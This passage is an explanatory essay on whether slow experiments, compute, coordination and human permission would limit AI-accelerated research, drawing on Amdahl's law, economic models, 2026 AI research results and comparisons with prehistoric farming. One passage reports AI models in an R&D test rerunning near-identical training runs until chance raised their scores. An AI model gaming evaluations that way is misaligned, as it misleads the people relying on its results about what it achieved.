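*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait. It gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour of choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 0.2 hours, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours and is only 2.5 times as fast.

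The general formula is known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / [w + (1 − w)/s]

Here *w* is the share of the time that can't be shortened, and *s* is how much faster everything else becomes. In the shopping example, *w* is one third and *s* is 10. Even with instant travel, the trip would be at most three times as fast. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies the same law to AI. If waiting for experiments takes half of a project's time, thinking 100 times as fast only about doubles the overall pace. If waiting takes 1 per cent of the time, the same speedup makes the project about 50 times as fast.

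Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the waiting time isn't fixed, because a good thinker can find ways to reduce it. Existing data may already contain the answer, or a faster test may be just as reliable. A researcher can also run several tests at once and separate the results afterwards, or build a device that will work whichever theory is true.

Another way is to replace one slow test with many quick, less reliable ones. If each quick test is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority result of 25 tests is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the tests share a flaw, repeating them doesn't help. For example, tasting a thousand boiled cassava roots would wrongly suggest every time that they were safe.

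Some of the historical examples are stronger than others. One is the Human Genome Project, which finished early because researchers kept improving their methods. But it took 13 years instead of 15, a speed-up of only about 15 per cent, although most of the mapping took place in the last two years. Space probes are a better example. Engineers can't easily test and fix a probe after launch, so they think much harder beforehand and give it instruments that can run many different experiments.

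Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that Einstein's theory of general relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it with new observations during the 1919 eclipse. They think careful reasoners could already tell it was right. But the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, an excellent reasoner who had correctly predicted Neptune, had earlier used much the same method to explain the oddity by proposing an unseen planet, which turned out not to exist. Thinking can narrow down the possible answers, but it is easier to tell in hindsight when it was enough to find the right one.

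### How far thought can replace experiments

AI research is the most important case of this dispute, because faster AI research could speed up progress in everything else. Its experiments run on computers, so the scarce input is computing power. How much faster could research go if AI systems supplied a huge amount of thinking but computing power stayed the same?

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the question with a standard formula from economics:

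pace = [αKᵖ + (1 − α)Lᵖ]^(1/p)

*K* is computing power and *L* is the amount of thinking, and both start at 1. The weight *α* is 0.5. The exponent *p*, which economists write as ρ, measures how easily thought can replace experiments. When *p* is 0, more thinking can always make up for a lack of computing power, though less and less efficiently. When *p* is below 0, more thinking can make up for it only up to a limit. When *p* is −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with *α* as the share of time that can't be shortened.

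If *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, *Lᵖ* shrinks to nothing whenever *p* is negative. The maximum pace is then 0.5^(1/p).

| *p* | Pace with 100 times as much thinking | Pace with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | No limit |

The research group Epoch AI has used a value of about −0.4, based on how American factories substitute workers for machines. At that value, even unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. The essay argues that the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Factory estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Researchers can also learn from smaller experiments or stop unpromising ones early.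 More efficient AI software also lets them run more experiments on the same computers.

A comment on the essay questions the formula because it has absurd implications. If today's AI researchers had only one person with an abacus to do their calculations, the formula, with a value of −0.4, would imply that giving them all the world's modern chips would make their progress only a few times as fast. The result depends on whether thinking or computing power is already the scarcer input, and nobody has measured this well. The essay estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of software progress equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in computing power within a year, without any new hardware.

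The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that progress will be so fast. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he argues that research depends on exploring data, building intuition and getting lucky. His team once found that a small set of examples for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics, which nobody had aimed for. A reply to his post points out that forecasts of very fast progress already assume AI systems that can do all of a researcher's job, including the messy parts. Several results from 2026 show how far AI had progressed towards that.

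### What AI achieved in 2026

Mathematicians can check a proof without any experiment. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991. Thought alone was enough to settle it. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer, and it formalised the exponent in Lean. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

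Inventing a way to train AI requires experiments, but only on computers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after adjusting for the extra time it took, and Fable's achieved no gain.

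Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Random variation could easily explain their results, as it could for a prehistoric band comparing recipes, but the models' transcripts include acknowledgments of this. The training data for two newer models probably included the human method, and they still didn't fully match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

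Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI systems even more freedom. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave an AI agent six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments to answer each one. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

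These agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent, so slow experiments were not what limited them. They proposed directions much like those the human researchers took, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing better tests.

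The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote the study, acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI progress would be explosive. But a second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

Protein design depends much more on the physical world. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's general-purpose models had designed proteins to bind to five targets, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026).

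| Task | What a test required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | A check of the reasoning | Famous problems solved |
| A new training method | Training runs on computers | At most 15 per cent of the human gain |
| Open-ended AI research | Choosing and running suitable experiments on computers | Experts rejected both papers |
| Protein design | Making and testing real proteins | About 11 per cent of designs worked |

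AI did worse at research that needed only computers than at protein design, which depends on physical experiments, so contact with the physical world was not the main obstacle. The proofs and the proteins both had a clear test of success that the AI couldn't easily fool, while in the open-ended research the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as good evidence.

An 11 per cent success rate is also high enough to be useful, because laboratories can test many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance of working, 20 designs have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that works. The first steps of the scenario that Kelly ridiculed have therefore more or less happened. But attaching to a target is only the start of making a medicine, and the later tests on patients are much slower.

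This comparison is rough because the four tasks differ in many ways. The models that failed at AI research were also older than those that designed the proteins, so newer models might do better.

### Was the human delay mostly waiting?

The delay was long enough for many slow experiments. If each result took 20 years, as it might with a slow poison, people could still have run 14,400 experiments one after another in the 288,000 years between the Jebel Irhoud fossils and the first farms. Even if the delay began only 50,000 years ago, they had time for 1,900. Many groups could also have experimented at the same time.

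So waiting for results probably explains only a small part of the delay, unless farming required an extremely long chain of discoveries that each depended on the last. In Zaire, an experiment that took less than a week happened 15 years after the highway opened. More often, people had the results but couldn't learn from them, because they had no way to measure cyanide, no written records and too few cases to compare. Small groups could also lose what they had learned.

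Growing crops involved some unavoidable waiting, since most give only one harvest a year. But people in south-west Asia took 4,000 years, or about 4,000 harvests, to become farmers, and a careful plant breeder would need far fewer. Better experiments could not have shortened the wait during the ice age, because they could not have made the weather steadier.

Methods such as controlled comparison and chemical measurement are inventions too, and AI systems learn about them from human writing. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested show that a system can know about good experiments without designing them well. But this is a problem of judgement, which AI developers could solve even if real-world experiments don't get any faster.

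Some things will still take AI years to learn. Banea and colleagues could measure the poison in cassava flour within days, but researchers had to follow children as they grew up to find out whether small doses cause a lasting decline in their thinking.

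## Which causes of the delay would AI systems face?

AI systems would avoid most of the causes that probably held foragers back. They start with much of what people have written down, companies can copy them exactly, and millions can run at once. They still face two problems similar to those of foragers, since copies may think too much alike and there may not be enough chips to run them. People can also decide how much power to let AI systems have, which is an obstacle foragers never faced.

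| Cause of the delay | How it slowed foragers | Does it apply to AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Little inherited knowledge | People knew only what others could show or tell them | Weakly: they start with much of what is written, but some knowledge is unwritten |
| Few minds | A few million people produced few inventions | No, if there are enough chips |
| Poor contact | Groups drifted apart and seldom met | Weakly: agents can share files at once, but large numbers are hard to coordinate |
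| Loss in copying | Rare skills died with the people who had them | Hardly: trained systems copy exactly, though notes between agents can leave things out |
| Slow generations | A generation took about 25 years | No: a new copy needs no childhood |
| Unfavourable climate | Unsteady weather made crops unreliable | Not directly: shortages of chips and electricity are the nearest counterpart |

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

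An AI system trained on the internet starts with knowledge that people have written down, which is probably the most important difference between AI systems and early humans. It starts much closer to Bob, the average American in Grace's thought experiment, than to Alice, the Stone Age genius, who had nothing to read.

However, Grace points out that people inherit a lot that isn't on the internet. They copy habits and customs, and they learn directly from one another. They also benefit from the thinking that went into the objects they inherit. A factory's owner, for example, benefits from the intellectual work of the people who built it, even if the owner couldn't explain that work. The Tukanoan recipe for bitter cassava was also unwritten until anthropologists described it.

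Grace expects AI systems to be able to pick up such knowledge the way people do, if they get the same opportunities. They may also need to learn it only once. Patel told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, in *Human evolution and AI evolution* (Greenberg, 2024), that a copy of an AI employee would have all the original's unwritten knowledge of the company, including who works there and what they plan to do. If a job takes a year to learn, training 1,000 human recruits takes 1,000 person-years, whereas one AI system could spend a year learning it and then be copied 1,000 times.

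Human learning is slow even with good teachers. Henrich told Patel that men in hunting societies can't yet feed themselves at 18. He said they peak physically in their early twenties, but the best hunters are between 36 and 40 because hunting takes so much knowledge of animals and their tracks.

Better AI systems also arrive faster than new human generations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that GPT-4 came out about four years after GPT-2, or a sixth of a human generation. GPT-2 wrote grammatical text that meant very little, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law.

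### How many copies can run?

The number of AI workers depends on how much computing power is available and how much each worker uses. Epoch AI estimated this for OpenAI in 2025, using its GPT-5 model. The calculation counts tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes:

number of workers = tokens produced per day / tokens needed for one person's daily work

OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models. These could do about 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5 needed 100 billion to 600 billion calculations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined this range with an estimate based on ChatGPT's usage and got about 19 trillion.

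There are two ways to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a full day's work would need between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

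Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million workers, or about 15 per chip, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to 300 million. An older method, which compares the chips' computing power with that of the human brain, gives only about 116,000 workers if a brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The estimate of 7 million applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million people.

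Even so, one company's chips could do as much of this limited work as 7 million people, slightly more than the estimated 6 million foragers alive just before farming began. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives a newer, worldwide estimate based on the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 million to 171 million agents using the best models on chips shipped through 2027, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model. Since agents can work nights and weekends, Li and Bye equate them to between 140 million and 700 million full-time employees by hours worked. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

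These numbers are growing very quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. By Kremer's rough figures, the human population once took about 275,000 years to grow 3.3-fold. In Kremer's model, a shortage of minds keeps invention slow. Of the causes of the delay, this one affects AI systems least.

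### Dividing the work

Many minds help only if they do different things. Foragers living far apart must often have invented the same things separately, and AI systems could waste effort similarly. *Even after R&amp;D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two copies of the same research paper are worth no more than one.

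Trammell argues that research depends on the scarcer of two things, researchers and ways to divide their work and combine the results. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer in human history. If the number of AI researchers grew very fast, the difficulty of dividing the work could become the tighter limit instead.

Trammell's model has three possible outcomes. If methods of dividing work improve as fast as the supply of research effort, progress explodes as in standard models. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, progress explodes later. If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which outcome is most likely, although Trammell expects some kind of explosion.

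AI systems should be much easier to coordinate than people, especially foraging groups that spoke different languages and met once a year. New copies can start with the same weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned, and they can read one another's code and records of experiments without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time gain when machines take over research.

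Patel expects that learning to organise AI workers will take longer. He told Greenberg that people have spent thousands of years learning to run larger companies and states, so an efficient company made up entirely of AI systems would probably take at least many years to develop. That would be a delay, but such companies could try out many arrangements at once and copy the best one exactly, which human companies can't do because their best people leave and their habits change.

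Exact copying preserves what is in an agent's weights, but the agent usually keeps what it learns during a job in its working memory or in written notes. Another agent that takes over from those notes can miss something important, much as an apprentice can. An agent also can't pass on an idea it hasn't grasped, the problem named in the title of *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026).

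### Mistakes, chance meetings and shocks

In March 2025, Patel asked Henrich whether AI systems would be so good at sharing knowledge that their world would become unrecognisable to us. Patel suggested that they could copy everything they knew and meet everyone at once, so people might seem as isolated to them as the Tasmanians seem to us. Henrich agreed that AI could greatly expand the collective brain, but he worried about losing some of the untidiness that produces new ideas.

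He first mentioned chance meetings. Researchers used phone data to identify Silicon Valley companies whose employees visited the same coffee shops, and found that those companies were more likely to cite one another's patents. He also mentioned copying mistakes, which he credits with many innovations. Human societies also suffer shocks such as wars, pandemics and bad weather, which force people to try new things. A system that was too uniform might have too few of these sources of innovation.

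This problem might be serious under Henrich's equation for the growth of a skill, −α + β(ε + ln *N*), where α is the loss in copying, β is the variation between copiers, ε is a constant and *N* is the number of copiers. Exact copying makes both α and β zero, so the skill neither declines nor improves, however many copies there are.

A little variation is enough to change this. If α is zero, β is 0.1 and there are a million learners, skill rises by 0.1 × (0.577 + 13.816), or about 1.44 units per generation. A thousand human learners with α at 7 and β at 1 gain 0.48. AI systems could therefore have a tenth of the human variation and still improve three times as much per generation, as long as they could identify the best version. Language models already vary, because they generate words partly at random and give different answers under different instructions.

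The calculation assumes that the variations are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Trammell thinks that even if the copies were all as clever as Einstein, they would share many biases. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it.

A standard result in statistics shows how much shared errors can matter. If *n* copies each estimate something and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

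n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and adding more would hardly help. But this limit applies only when the copies answer the same question. If each copy writes a different part of a program or checks a different proof, a million copies still do a million pieces of work.

Patel suggested that the errors that people criticise language models for might be a source of creativity. Henrich thought there might be a way to harness those errors. He was more doubtful that AI would have come up with some of the most important human innovations, which were social rather than technical. His example was the Western Church's rules on marriage, which he believes broke up large kin groups in Europe and transformed its societies. Nobody designed that result, and it took centuries to appear.

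He also warned that an exact copy of a successful organisation might not work a decade later, when everything around it had changed, but he accepted that running many different versions could solve this. Companies can deliberately make AI systems more varied, and Trammell expects them eventually to be more varied than human teams. Lack of variety therefore looks like a weakness of current systems that developers can reduce, though nobody knows how easily.

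### Experiments with groups of agents

Researchers have begun to test whether groups of language-model agents build up anything like a culture. *TerraLingua* (2026) placed agents in a simulated world and found that they could build institutions, establish norms and reuse things other agents had made. They did so when environmental pressure, limits on each agent's thinking or memory, and shared objects reinforced one another. Without these conditions, the agents' societies collapsed or stopped developing.

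The second condition is surprising because one might expect agents with better memories to accumulate more. Perhaps agents that forget have more reason to leave records for others. The experiment suggests that for culture to build up, capable agents need suitable conditions as well as contact with each other, as people did.

In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes ran another experiment, which followed agents over 10 generations. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the agents repeatedly played a donor game, in which a player can give something up to benefit another. After each generation, the most successful half survived. New agents replaced the others and devised their strategies after getting advice from the survivors.

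| Model behind the agents | Cooperation over 10 generations |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Increased |
| Gemini 1.5 | No reliable increase |
| GPT-4o | Decreased |

The same arrangement for passing on advice led to improvement with one model and decline with another. This is reminiscent of Henrich's theory, in which a fairly small difference in how well people learn can decide whether a skill grows or decays. But the new agents might have become more or less cooperative regardless of which players survived. The later market study added a neutral condition, without selection, to separate this kind of change from the effect of selection. Its agents also weren't told the rules of the market, so they couldn't work out a good strategy in advance.

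All three models in the donor game are now old. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) reports that more recent agents communicate by choice, so they may need less encouragement to share what they know.

Cooperating in a game or forming norms in a simulated world is still quite different from producing useful knowledge. Trammell proposes a more direct test by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Above some group size, extra agents should mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then measure how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Until someone runs this test, the claim that a million AI researchers would far outperform a thousand rests mainly on theory.

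### Chips, customers and permission

Like the ice age, a shortage of chips is a constraint that greater intelligence can't immediately remove. Epoch AI found that in 2025 four chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of two essential inputs, fast memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. The leading AI companies have grown faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total production within a few years. Spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year.

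Electricity is another possible limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before they ran into limits on power and other resources, probably within a decade.

But people can spend money to reduce these shortages, whereas foragers could not change the ice age climate. A chip shortage also slows the growth of an AI workforce that is already large, while forager populations were small to begin with. If chip production stopped growing, the existing chips would keep running, and better software could get more work out of them. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

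Customers may also be slow to find uses for these agents. Li and Bye see a real possibility that companies will build far more capacity than anyone wants to buy. However, in an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed American adults, published in August 2026, one in five said that AI now did tasks they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. Slow adoption would delay AI's effects on the economy, but it wouldn't cause the systems to lose any knowledge.

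Governments and other institutions could hold AI back for longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which technology advances ten times as fast while people stay the same. For decision-makers, this would be like living through an ordinary century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Slow institutions might delay AI by taking years to approve its uses, but they might also write rules too slowly to restrain it.

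Grace thinks AI systems' power will depend heavily on what society allows them to do. A person's power depends greatly on whether they have a job, are a citizen or hold office. AI systems will probably not receive wages, so the money they earn will go to their owners. People may also avoid giving important work to systems they can't trust, even those that are good at it. An AI system could be extremely capable and still own nothing and have no authority.

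Human prehistory provides no example of this kind of limit, because foragers didn't need another species' permission to act. The limit also restricts AI systems more than their owners, who could gain a great deal of power from the systems' work. It lasts only while people choose to enforce it. Li and Bye report that the revenues of leading AI companies have recently been growing about fivefold a year, which gives those companies a strong reason to let their systems do more.
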